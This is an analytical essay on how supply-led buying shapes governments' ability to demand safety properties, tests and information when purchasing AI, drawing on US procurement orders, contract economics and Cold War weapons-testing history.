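# Supply-led procurement and safety requirements in government AI buying

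## What does it mean for vendors to set the agenda?

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. The US federal government spends nearly $1 trillion a year this way, according to the White House's 2025 executive order *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement*. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small but fast-growing part of government purchasing. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* reports that British government AI contracts had reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in the whole of 2024.

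In supply-led procurement, the supplier, more than the buyer, determines what is on offer, on what terms and with what evidence that it works. In the usual account of procurement, officials first identify a need, then specify what would meet it and ask companies for offers. Much AI reaches governments by the supply-led route. A company builds a chatbot or an image-analysis tool for the general market, then sells it to public agencies as well. Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, argues that the old relation between state and supplier has reversed, so that vendors now "drive the agenda" and decide what public systems are for. Sinha's main example is digital identity, where a handful of suppliers promoted systems that give private companies access to personal data, although more private designs existed. The essay relies on cases, without measurements, and does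 not distinguish between several ways in which a vendor can take the lead. These need to be separated because they affect safety at different moments in a purchase.

### The purchase cycle

Officials carry a purchase through six stages: need, requirement, solicitation, evaluation, award and monitoring. A requirement is a written statement of what the system must do or be, which officials can use to judge offers and deliveries. A solicitation is the published invitation to make offers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses three broader phases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Pre-award covers the work up to the solicitation, award covers the evaluation and choice of a vendor, and post-award covers oversight. A safety requirement can enter at any stage, and its form depends on the stage.

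| Stage | What officials do | How a safety requirement can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Identify a problem | They judge how much harm a faulty system could do |
| Requirement | Write down what the system must do or be | They include the safety properties they want |
| Solicitation | Invite offers | They tell vendors which documents and test results to supply |
| Evaluation | Compare the offers | They test the candidate systems themselves |
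| Award | Sign a contract | They make the vendor's promises binding and secure a right to test again |
| Monitoring | Check what the vendor delivers | They repeat the tests and enforce the terms |

Before awarding a contract, an agency that dislikes a vendor's answer can turn to a competitor. Afterwards, it can enforce only what the contract contains, and adding a safety term generally requires the vendor's consent. Monitoring also matters more for AI than for most goods, because vendors keep updating their models and a model can become less reliable over time, which engineers call model drift.

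In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, issued guidance on buying AI that follows much the same order. According to GAO's summary, agencies should determine early whether a system is likely to support a "high-impact" use, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, civil rights or human safety. They should then state in the solicitation what documentation such a system requires from vendors. OMB also wants agencies to test systems before awarding a contract and, in any independent evaluation, to use data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble what the system will encounter in use.

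All of this applies only when a public body buys AI. The Open Contracting Partnership found that public bodies also get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in software they already have. Nobody writes a solicitation for a feature that arrives in an update, so most of what the table describes never happens.

### Three kinds of safety requirement

A safety requirement is a requirement that a system have a safety property, pass a test, or come with information that lets the buyer judge its safety. Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. The agency could require a property, such as that the chatbot never reveal one claimant's records to another. It could require a test, such as that the chatbot answer a thousand questions from the agency's own caseworkers before launch and get no more than ten wrong. Or it could require information,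 such as the vendor's list of known failures and two weeks' notice before the vendor changes the underlying model.

An agency has reason to want privacy promises, tests and lists of known failures, because each is limited on its own. A privacy promise is worth little if nobody can check it. A test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and a vendor that knows the questions in advance can tune the system to them. A list of known failures may reveal a danger the agency had not considered, but it does not oblige the vendor to fix anything.

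A use limit, unlike a safety requirement, restricts what the buyer may do with the system. For instance, a clause might forbid the agency to track named individuals with the chatbot. The agency would break that limit by tracking people, whereas the vendor would break a safety requirement if the chatbot leaked records. Both clauses may protect the public and are easily grouped as "safety terms", but they point to opposite conclusions about bargaining power. A vendor that could dictate the contract would tend to promise little about its system and keep whatever use limits it liked, while a buyer in that position would demand promises and remove the limits. The 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic concerned use limits, so it is only indirect evidence about what a government can demand of a system's reliability.

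### Four things a vendor may control

A vendor may control the technology by deciding what to build, how to train it and when to change it. It may control the statement of need by persuading an agency that it has a problem the product solves. It may control the contract terms when the agency starts from commercial terms, the conditions the vendor offers its ordinary customers. And it may control the evidence of performance when the only test results anyone has seen come from its own staff.

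A buyer that does not control the technology can still control much of the contract terms and the evidence about how well the technology performs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's common buying, offers other agencies models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through a platform called USAi. GSA does not help design these models, but its officials told the Government Accountability Office that they run their own performance tests on leading models. They also wrote contract language that limits vendors' access to users' conversations.

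The main distinction GAO's auditors draw is between agency-directed purchases, which start from a need the agency has defined, and vendor-driven purchases, in which industry introduces an AI capability the agency had not specified. For example, GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot for which GSA had no defined requirement. The auditors say agency-directed buying is slow but lets officials write AI terms that reflect what the agency needs. They say vendor-driven buying brings upgrades sooner but exposes the agency to unexpected costs and model drift where the contract lacks AI terms.

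Whether an agency or a vendor first thought of a purchase is weaker evidence about safety than who wrote the contract and who ran the tests. One of GAO's examples of an agency-directed purchase is a generative AI tool (one that produces text) for drafting local plans to reduce disaster damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency knew what it wanted, but to meet its deadlines it ordered the tool through an existing contract, and under those terms it could not require the vendor to carry out testing after the award.

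### Why frontier AI is supply-led

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities produced one on their own, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count of AI models, but the margin is too wide for the selection to explain it.

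Private investment in AI companies far exceeds US federal spending commitments on AI. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) puts this investment at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, up 127.5% in a year, with $285.9 billion of it in the United States. The worldwide total rises to $581.7 billion when mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings are included. The Open Contracting Partnership puts US federal commitments to AI at $5.6 billion for the whole period from 2022 to 2024. Investment and purchases are different kinds of sum, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide to bargaining power. OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors in one round in March 2025. Four months later, the Department of Defense signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. A company with OpenAI's level of backing can afford to turn down most government contracts, even if it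 values the prestige.

Because vendors control the technology, they also control much of the evidence about it. Developers released 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets customers send queries to the vendor's computers without ever holding the model itself. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and made it open source for four. Stanford HAI adds that the most capable models are now the least transparent: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest systems, which makes it harder for outsiders to audit how a model was developed and to check safety claims. An agency with API access can still test how a model behaves, but it cannot inspect how the vendor made it, and may not learn that the vendor has changed it unless the contract requires notice. However, the second most common kind of release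 was the unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify. An agency that picks one of these can at least keep using the version it tested.

### The 2025 orders on federal buying

US policy has since pushed agencies further toward products that vendors have already built. President Trump signed two executive orders on procurement on April 15, 2025. One of them, *Ensuring Commercial, Cost-Effective Solutions in Federal Contracts* (Executive Order 14271), requires agencies to buy commercial products and services "to the maximum extent practicable". A contracting officer who wants something non-commercial must now give specific reasons, with market research and a price analysis, and the agency's senior procurement executive must approve or refuse the proposal in writing.

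Congress enacted the preference for commercial products and services in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, but agencies have not followed it very closely. In *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services*, OMB director Vought (2026) noted that more than two-thirds of federal contract spending in fiscal year 2024 still went to non-commercial products and services. He told agencies to report their recent non-commercial awards and to explain each one above $10 million that they did not plan to replace with a commercial product.

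Executive Order 14271 makes some safety requirements harder to ask for, though it forbids none of them and its policy extends to commercial products that a vendor can modify for the government. If no product on the market meets a safety requirement, an official who insists on it may turn a commercial purchase into a custom one, and then have to write a justification and get a senior official's signature. An official in a hurry therefore has a reason to ask only for what vendors already offer. This is an inference from the rules, and the record since 1994 suggests that agencies can resist such pressure for a long time.

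Executive Order 14275, signed the same day, covers the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, which by the White House's count had grown to more than 2,000 pages. Trump directed officials to keep only the provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement. He also told them to consider letting the non-statutory ones expire after four years unless renewed by the FAR Council, which writes the rulebook. The council first issued model text for immediate use, and virtually all agencies adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley's September 2026 alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The council then moved to formal rulemaking. It proposed rules on June 23 and September 18, 2026, opening eight of twelve planned rulemakings, according to Wiley's running guide, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The council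 expected to propose the last four in 2026 and has given no date for final rules.

Some of the changes affect the stages where safety requirements originate. OMB (2026) described how, under the June proposals, a one-page tip sheet would replace five pages of rules on written acquisition plans, and agencies could plan some purchases orally. Wiley's lawyers expect some of the largest effects to come from Part 12, where the council proposes to cut the requirements that apply to commercial purchases. OMB defends the overhaul as a way to get speed, competition and value. More competition could help a cautious buyer, since an agency with several willing vendors can turn down one that refuses a test. Any loss would come from officials having to think of writing a plan or inserting a clause themselves when a rule no longer prompts them to.

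### The question and its rival

Supply-led buying may weaken a government's ability to demand safety properties, tests and information. A contract without safety terms is not enough to show this, because the buyer may never have wanted such terms. Officials may care more about speed, price or freedom of use, and political leaders may treat adopting AI as a goal in its own right. Sinha partly accepts this rival explanation, blaming both vendors and administrators who will not ask whether the technology fits the problem. Sinha also accuses the European Commission, which has committed €1.3 billion to AI for 2025 to 2027, of treating AI as an end in itself. The American orders fit the rival explanation too, because a government that tells its agencies to buy what the market offers has chosen to let vendors lead.

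If safety terms are weak because vendors control the purchase, agencies would be asking for stronger terms and failing to get them, and the same agency would get better terms when it had other vendors to choose from. If the buyer's priorities are the cause, safety terms would be missing even where the agency wrote the requirement and had a choice of suppliers, and the agency would use its bargaining power for something else. Lack of skill can make these explanations harder to tell apart, because an agency may want a safe system and find a vendor willing to promise one, but still not know what terms to write. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported limited access to technical experts, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

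## What do theories of innovation and contracts predict?

Economists have long disagreed about whether new technology begins with what science and suppliers can make (technology push) or with what users need (demand pull). Supply-led procurement looks like technology push carried into government buying. However, this debate is about where innovations come from, so predictions about safety need a further argument. The economics of contracts supplies one, because it deals with what a supplier does when the buyer cannot write every requirement into the contract or check everything afterwards.

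### Where innovations come from

The best-known statement of technology push is *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that Vannevar Bush, who directed US wartime research, sent to the president in July 1945 (reissued by the US National Science Foundation; NSF, 2023). Bush argued that new products and processes rest on principles that come from basic research. He thought the same of weapons, and asked for a civilian body, funded directly by Congress, that could start its own military research alongside the work the Army and Navy controlled. Scientists could then pursue a weapon that no officer had requested. Under Bush's plan the government would have paid for much of the push, whereas private investors pay for most of it in frontier AI, which gives a government less say over the direction.

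Jacob Schmookler used patent records in 1966 to argue for demand pull, the idea that demand drives invention. According to Scherer (1982), *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, the argument rests on the premises that people who can invent are widespread and go where the profit is, and that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because it pays better and partly because more inventors run into its problems. Schmookler compared investment in up to 23 industries with the number of patents on equipment for those industries. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the differences in patenting, but the patents made up only 6 to 8% of the US total, and older industries such as clothing and paper were over-represented. Scherer repeated the comparison with 8,875 patents from large companies, spread over 245 manufacturing industries, and found that demand still mattered,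 but much less than Schmookler had found. Investment accounted for about 54% of the differences in equipment patents, and measures of demand for industrial materials accounted for only 15 to 20% of the differences in materials patents.

If Schmookler is right, an AI company will build for whoever buys the most, currently businesses and consumers. A model that looks like pure technology push to a benefits agency may therefore be a response to other customers' demand. It will suit the agency where the agency's needs resemble theirs.

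Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies that had made demand pull popular and found many of their conclusions invalid. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included influences unrelated to market demand, and they did not all ask the same question. Researchers had also left out basic research and chosen cases in ways that favoured their conclusion. For instance, a sample of successful products will nearly always appear to show the power of demand, because successful products are the ones that found buyers. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient, and that supply also matters.

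The same difficulty affects the distinction between agency-directed and vendor-driven purchases. Once an agency has bought a vendor's product, its officials can usually name a need that the product meets. If needs named after the purchase count, almost every purchase is agency-directed. The distinction is useful only if officials wrote the need down before they saw the product.

Later reviews favoured neither side of the debate. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, judged the empirical studies inconclusive. *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, a later analysis of the most influential articles, confirms that both technology and demand are sources of innovation and adds that firms need certain competences to match the two.

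In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) objected that demand-pull theories reduce technical progress to choosing among available technologies, while technology-push theories leave out economic activity. He proposed instead that engineers in a field work within a technological paradigm, and that economic and institutional forces help to select which paradigm becomes established. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, describe a paradigm as a shared outlook on which problems matter, what users want and what makes one product better than another. Improvements then tend to continue in the same direction for long periods, along what Dosi calls a trajectory. Civilian and military aircraft, for example, followed distinct trajectories, each with its own steady trade-offs between power, weight, speed and range.

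Dosi's account comes closest to a prediction about safety, because a paradigm includes its own standards of performance. If AI developers judge models mainly by their scores in coding and mathematics, they will improve those scores, and a government that later sets a different standard will find few products designed to meet it. The aircraft example suggests that a large buyer can sustain a separate line of development, though an agency that buys a small share of a vendor's output has much less leverage than an air force.

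Still, none of these theories shows that a supply-led purchase is less safe. An agency can buy a very safe product it never asked for because a company persuaded it to, or write a detailed specification for a dangerous one. To show that supply-led purchases are less safe, a theory would also have to explain why the vendor would supply less safety than the agency would be willing to pay for.

### What a contract leaves out

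Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, give such a reason. They ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. A contract can describe a basic service and its price, but nobody can foresee every situation that will arise. The contractor can therefore save money in ways that make the service worse without breaking the contract. In symbols:

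B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B is the benefit of the service to society, and C is the contractor's cost of supplying it. B₀ and C₀ are their values for the basic service in the contract. The contractor can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, both measured in dollars. Cost-cutting effort saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Quality effort raises quality by β(i), net of the cost of making the improvement.

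The best outcome for both sides together is the one that maximises −b(e) + c(e) + β(i) − e − i, the total gain after paying for the effort. Write b′(e) and c′(e) for the quality lost and the money saved by one more dollar of cost-cutting effort. The best level of that effort, e\*, satisfies

−b′(e\*) + c′(e\*) = 1.

In words, the last dollar of effort should save a dollar after subtracting the damage to quality. But a private contractor keeps the savings and leaves the damage to the government, so it chooses a level e_M at which

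c′(e_M) = 1.

The contractor's calculation no longer includes the damage. Because each extra dollar of effort saves less than the one before, the contractor keeps cutting past the best level, so e_M is greater than e\*.

The contractor also puts too little effort into improving quality. To get paid for an improvement that the contract does not mention, it has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally. The best level of effort satisfies β′(i\*) = 1, but the contractor stops where ½β′(i_M) = 1 because it receives only half the gain from each extra dollar it spends.

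A government employee, by contrast, needs permission to make either kind of change. The employee therefore takes the damage from cost cuts into account, but gains less from good ideas. The model implies that private provision always costs less, while its quality may be higher or lower. That comparison is of limited use for frontier AI, which almost no government could build, but the model's account of how private contractors behave still applies. A chatbot vendor might switch an agency to a smaller AI model that is cheaper to run, or assign fewer staff to investigate reported errors. Neither change would breach a contract that promises only access to the chatbot.

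Much depends on who holds the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which economists call residual control rights. The agency holds these rights if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but the vendor holds them if it offers the model through an API.

Hart and colleagues apply their model mainly to private prisons, where they find serious gaps even in good contracts. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for prisons, but most required a written policy on a subject without specifying its contents. An AI contract that requires only "documentation of testing" has the same weakness, since a thin report would satisfy it.

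The worst case in the paper is a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract described the types of workers to hire, yet ESMOR could comply while hiring guards who had guarded goods in warehouses. It gave them less training than the contract required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The wider evidence was thin. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones and rated all three highly. Over fifteen months, however, the private prison reported 214 injuries, against 21 and 51 at the public ones, though differences in reporting may explain part of the gap.

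Hart and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about private suppliers of weapons. Cost cuts could be seriously harmful here too, but a government can limit the damage by requiring a weapon to meet well-specified performance standards, and private firms have stronger reasons to innovate. The prediction for AI therefore depends on how much of safety an agency can write into a contract. It can set a limit of ten wrong answers in a thousand, much like a performance standard for a weapon. Good behaviour in situations that nobody has listed is harder to specify, as is the quality of a prison guard.

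### Quality that the buyer cannot see

In the 1997 model, the government can see how good the service is, even though it could not prove this in court. That makes the model fairly optimistic, because if both sides can see that an extra test would be worth more than it costs, they can agree on a price for it after the award. But an agency buying a frontier AI model often does not know how carefully the vendor tested it, and cannot tell whether a new version is worse until something goes wrong.

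Hidden quality weakens competition as well as contracts. If an agency cannot tell a thoroughly tested model from a rival's less thoroughly tested one, it will not pay more for the first, so the careful vendor spends money on testing without earning more. Economists often illustrate this with used cars, where buyers who cannot recognise a good car refuse to pay the price of one, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

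Hart and colleagues similarly think competition would work well for schools, because parents can judge quality and move their children, but less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. More bidders should therefore improve the safety of AI purchases mainly where the agency can test the systems itself or rely on somebody who has. Without such tests, bidders compete on price and on qualities that show up in a demonstration.

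### Lock-in after the award

An agency's alternatives shrink after an award, as its staff learn the chosen system, its engineers connect other software to it, and the losing bidders pursue other work. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson described how such changes can turn competition among many suppliers into a negotiation between two parties with few alternatives. Lock-in occurs when changing vendors would cost so much that the current vendor does not believe the buyer's threat to leave.

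Hart and colleagues use foreign policy to show how hard it can be for a government to change its mind after signing a contract. If a private company ran American diplomacy under a contract, a government that wanted a new policy towards Russia would have to pay the company to change course. An agency that wants a new safety test a year after awarding a contract is in a similar position.

In the 1997 model, the government and the contractor depend on each other, since the contractor has no other customer for its prison. A frontier AI company sells nearly the same product to thousands of other customers. The agency may be unable to leave the vendor, while the vendor could lose the agency's business without much trouble, so the equal split that Hart and colleagues assume probably overstates the government's share.

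### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot under a contract that requires the vendor to do a thorough safety evaluation. The evaluation costs the vendor $3 million and is worth $10 million to the agency, because it prevents wrong decisions and leaks of personal data. Skipping it would destroy more value than it saves, so this case is harsher than those in the 1997 model, where Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut saves at least as much as it destroys.

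If the vendor receives the same payment either way, it saves $3 million by skipping the evaluation and handing over a superficial report. Now let p be the chance that the agency detects this, and W the payment that the agency then withholds. The vendor expects to lose p × W by skipping, so it carries out the evaluation only if

p × W ≥ $3 million.

If a vendor has a 20% chance of being caught skipping a $3 million evaluation and would lose $5 million if caught, its expected loss is $1 million, so skipping leaves it $2 million better off. To remove that gain, the agency could raise the chance of detection to at least 60%, perhaps by repeating part of the evaluation itself, or keep the chance at 20% and withhold at least $15 million. Where a vendor sells at a promotional price, the agency has hardly any payment to withhold, so a clause requiring an evaluation will have little force.

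The vendor can also decline the contract. Let m be its profit on the contract before paying for the evaluation, minus what it could earn by using the same staff and computers elsewhere. It will sign if m covers the cheaper option, either spending $3 million on the evaluation or accepting an expected loss of p × W.

| Chance of detection | Payment withheld | Expected loss from skipping | Vendor with m = $5 million | Vendor with m = $2 million |
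|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 million | $1 million | Signs and skips | Signs and skips |
| 80% | $5 million | $4 million | Signs and evaluates | Walks away |
| 20% | $20 million | $4 million | Signs and evaluates | Walks away |

Stricter enforcement makes the vendor with the larger margin do the evaluation, but it drives the other vendor away. The agency can bring that vendor back by raising the price by a little over $1 million, which is worthwhile because the evaluation is worth $10 million. An official may therefore conclude that vendors refuse safety terms when they would accept them at a higher price.

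Lock-in weakens the agency's bargaining position after the award. Suppose the contract didn't mention an evaluation, and the agency asks for one a year later. It threatens to move to a rival that would carry one out on otherwise equal terms. Moving would cost $12 million in new software connections, data transfer and staff training. The evaluation is worth $10 million to the agency, so moving would leave it $2 million worse off than staying without one. The vendor can work this out too, so the threat isn't credible. The vendor can refuse, or ask almost $10 million for work that costs $3 million. Before the award, competition between bidders would have pushed the price of the evaluation down towards its cost.

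The threat to switch would become believable if switching cost less than $10 million, or if the harm recurred, since two years without an evaluation at $10 million a year would cost more than switching. Lock-in thus protects a vendor against complaints about harms that cost the buyer less than switching would.

### How much the buyer weighs

A vendor's willingness to walk away also depends on how much of its business the government provides. Rebesco and Manganiello (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence*, note that the US Defense Department is practically the only customer for large systems such as stealth bombers, and that for business software it needs much the same thing as any large company and can benefit from the choices other customers have made. Frontier chatbots are more like business software in this respect.

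The department's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, including OpenAI, each had a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If the government spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would equal 0.4% of that revenue. The revenue figure is rough, because annualized revenue extends the income of a short period over twelve months, and OpenAI declined to explain how it makes the calculation. The ceiling is the most that the government may spend under an agreement, so actual spending may be far lower and spread over several years.

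Anthropic, another of the four, has published firmer numbers in its filings for a stock-market listing. Its revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, just before it signed its agreement, so the agreement's $200 million ceiling equalled 17% of half a year's revenue. Revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and to $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The same ceiling is 0.6% of revenue for those nine months. In little more than a year, the government went from a potentially important customer to a minor one, even though it had not cut its offer.

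A frontier developer can afford to lose the revenue from a federal contract and, on Schmookler's premise about market size, has little reason to design a product around one. But a government's influence doesn't come only from revenue, because it can also regulate the company, and its purchases may reassure other buyers.

### Why the prediction may fail

A vendor with many customers also has more to lose from a public failure. Suppose that skipping the $3 million evaluation creates a 6% chance of a scandal that would cost the vendor $50 million in profit from its other customers. The expected loss is $3 million, which is enough to justify the evaluation even if the agency never checks anything. A company with $50 billion in revenue could lose $50 million from a fairly small scandal. A vendor's size could therefore make it more careful, even though it also makes the government a minor customer.

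Testing a product also costs less per customer when many customers buy it. Dosi and Nelson point out that one person's use of information does not reduce anyone else's ability to use it. A vendor can pay once for an evaluation and show the results to a thousand buyers, some of whom may be large banks or hospitals with demanding lawyers. A small agency may then receive a better-tested product than it could have paid for on its own. Hart and colleagues' model also allows for this, since private contractors in the model have more reason than public employees to improve quality.

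A supplier's concern for its reputation gives the government most protection against failures that other customers would care and hear about, and least where the government's needs are unusual or its work is secret. Banks and benefits agencies both want a chatbot that keeps records private, but few banks care whether it misstates the rules on disability payments. The public may never learn of a failure inside a classified military system.

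Giving the buyer more control also has a drawback, because a buyer that writes its requirements too early may write bad ones. Dosi and Nelson recall the Vasa, a seventeenth-century Swedish warship that sank almost immediately because the king had interfered with its design. They argue more generally that engineers cannot work out everything in advance and have to learn from use what works. The problem is acute for an agency buying AI, which may specify a test that models have outgrown by the time of delivery. Rebesco and Manganiello argue that infrequent contracts for a fixed model suit AI badly because of model drift. They run a company that sells AI to the Defense Department, so they have an interest in looser contracts, but their premise is sound. The Pentagon dropped many of its own specifications in the 1990s because of a similar worry about rigid requirements.

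In the worked example, an outdated evaluation would still cost $3 million but might be worth nothing, even if the agency enforced it strictly. The objection is weaker against requirements that state a result, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers on fresh cases, than against those that prescribe a design or a particular set of questions. It is weakest against a right to run new tests later, because the agency does not have to know in advance what it will need to test.

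### What each theory would lead one to observe

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same purchase. The contract for the New Jersey detention centre was loose about who could work as a guard, which fits the theory of incomplete contracts. But ESMOR also broke an explicit term on training, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce that term. Hart and colleagues note that lazy or unmotivated politicians write poor contracts and fail to supervise contractors. This overlaps with the rival explanation based on the buyer's priorities, so an agency's response to a breach also helps to distinguish the explanations.

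| Theory | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Technology push | Agencies buy systems that vendors had already developed, and state the need afterwards |
| Demand pull | AI products follow the wishes of the largest customers, and fit an agency where its needs are similar |
| Technological paths | Vendors improve what their field already measures, and are slow to meet a new safety standard |
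| Incomplete contracts | Safety holds up where a clause sets a measurable result, and slips where the contract is silent or asks only for documents |
| Hidden quality | More bidders bring lower prices, but safer systems only where the agency can test them |
| Lock-in | Agencies obtain terms before an award that vendors refuse or charge heavily for afterwards |
| Reputation | Vendors test unasked for failures that many customers fear, and neglect those peculiar to government |
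| Early specification | Some agency-written requirements prescribe outdated tests, and vendor-driven purchases do as well or better |
| Buyer's priorities | Safety terms are missing even where the agency had skilled staff and a choice of vendors, and officials let known breaches pass |

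## How did weapons testing become independent of the builders?

Weapons buyers had to decide whose test results to trust long before governments bought AI. In the United States, a separate Pentagon office now reviews the testing of major weapons, and federal law bars full production until that testing is complete. Congress made these rules after it stopped trusting evidence from manufacturers and the military offices that managed their contracts. Yet one of the most successful American missiles began as a project whose developers ignored the military's written requirements.

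### The Sidewinder

The Sidewinder is a short-range missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. William McLean and a small team developed it in the early 1950s at China Lake, the Navy's test station in the Mojave Desert. According to Invention & Technology's *Sidewinder*, the Navy and the Air Force had both written requirements for an all-weather missile. Those requirements favoured radar, because heat-seeking guidance does not work through clouds. *Freedom's Flying Snake*, a history from Marine Corps University Press, reports that the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics also wanted a large missile that could hit a bomber from as far away as possible. McLean thought official requirements were often impossible to meet and left out things engineers could build. He preferred to make the device first and write the requirement afterwards.

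After an early failure, a Navy pilot damaged a target drone with a Sidewinder in January 1954, according to Defense Media Network, and McLean's team kept adjusting the missile as firings continued. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sidewinder* describes a shoot-off in May 1956 between the Navy's missile and the Air Force's Falcon, which a much larger group at Hughes Aircraft had developed. The Air Force eventually adopted the Sidewinder too. But the missile may not have been as cheap as its reputation suggests. People who worked on the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that Washington had ordered, argued that nobody had counted all the money spent at China Lake.

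A buyer can therefore do well without a requirement, but China Lake was an unusual supplier. Its engineers worked for the government and did not profit from production. They had a firing range and Navy pilots at hand, so the Navy learned of failures as they happened. The government also held the design and could hire companies to manufacture it. An agency that receives a chatbot it never asked for usually has none of these advantages. Historians also write few books about unrequested weapons that failed, so the case has the same weakness that Mowery and Rosenberg found in studies of successful products.

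### One contract for the C-5A

For most weapons, the Pentagon relied on companies for the design and on a programme office for news of its progress. A programme office is the team of officers and civil servants who manage a weapon's development and purchase. In the 1960s, Air Force officials worried about companies that bid low to develop an aircraft and then charged heavily for production, when no rival had a competing design. Total package procurement was a reasonable response to this lock-in. It required companies to bid for development and production in a single contract, while they still had competitors.

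Lockheed won the best-known of these contracts in 1965, for the C-5A, a giant transport aircraft. The contract set prices and performance guarantees for an aircraft that nobody had yet designed in detail. Lockheed took weight out of the wing to meet its guarantees, and engineers later estimated that the wing would last about 8,000 flying hours instead of the required 30,000. In November 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost analyst in the Air Force, told a congressional committee that the cost overrun could reach about $2 billion, which the Air Force had not disclosed. The Air Force abolished his job about a year later.

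The guarantees had little force because enforcing them in full could have bankrupted Lockheed. The government instead renegotiated the contract, limiting the company's loss to about $200 million, and the Air Force paid for new wings in the 1980s. A penalty too damaging for the buyer to impose does not count towards W, the payment withheld in the earlier worked example.

### The Sergeant York gun

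The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, was an armoured anti-aircraft gun for protecting the Army's tanks. To save time, the Army built the programme around existing parts, including an old tank chassis and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter, and left two competing companies largely alone while they developed prototypes. Ford Aerospace won the competition in 1981.

GAO told Congress in 1984 that an Army check begun in November 1981 had indicated that Ford had not fixed the faults found in its gun during the competition. The Army then cancelled a seven-month test of reliability and durability because the prototypes were too defective to go through it. GAO reported in 1985 that the Army began production anyway, with little information about how reliable the gun was or how easily soldiers could maintain it. GAO also found too little operational testing before production in all the other major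 weapons it reviewed, including the F/A-18 fighter and the B-1B bomber. The F/A-18 later needed expensive modifications to correct problems that testers had found too late.

In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered $54 million of new tests of the DIVAD gun under battlefield conditions. Congress agreed to keep paying for the gun only if Weinberger certified that it met the specifications in its contract. A test office that Congress had created in 1983 monitored the tests, and its director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was not operationally effective. By then the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns, Time magazine reported in 1985. Weinberger cancelled the programme on August 27, 1985, saying that the gun was only marginally better than existing weapons and that stopping would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985).

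The Army had recommended continuing the program. Maloney, a recently retired three-star general, said in the Los Angeles Times (1986) that most of the money for the third year of production was already gone, so finishing it offered a very high return. He added that the Army considered a fleet of 263 guns an effective force. Maloney was right to compare the remaining cost with the benefit, but the same reasoning would justify finishing nearly any weapon that entered production before anyone had tested it properly. The Army had locked itself into the program, and the cancellation surprised its senior leaders as much as Ford's executives.

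### Firing at the Bradley

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle along with fuel, ammunition and missiles. In the mid-1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the Secretary of Defense, wanted the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at fully loaded Bradleys and record what would happen to the people inside. Burton accused the Army's laboratory of making the tests gentler, for instance by putting water in the fuel tanks and leaving out live ammunition. He later described the dispute in a book, *The Pentagon Wars*.

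Army engineers replied that they needed to study one effect at a time to improve their computer models, and that nobody expected a light vehicle to stop an anti-tank rocket. This is a fair defence of the early shots, but a test without fuel or ammunition cannot show whether a hit the crew might otherwise survive would set off an explosion that kills them. The Army eventually fired at loaded vehicles, and it gave later Bradleys heavier armour and inner liners to catch fragments.

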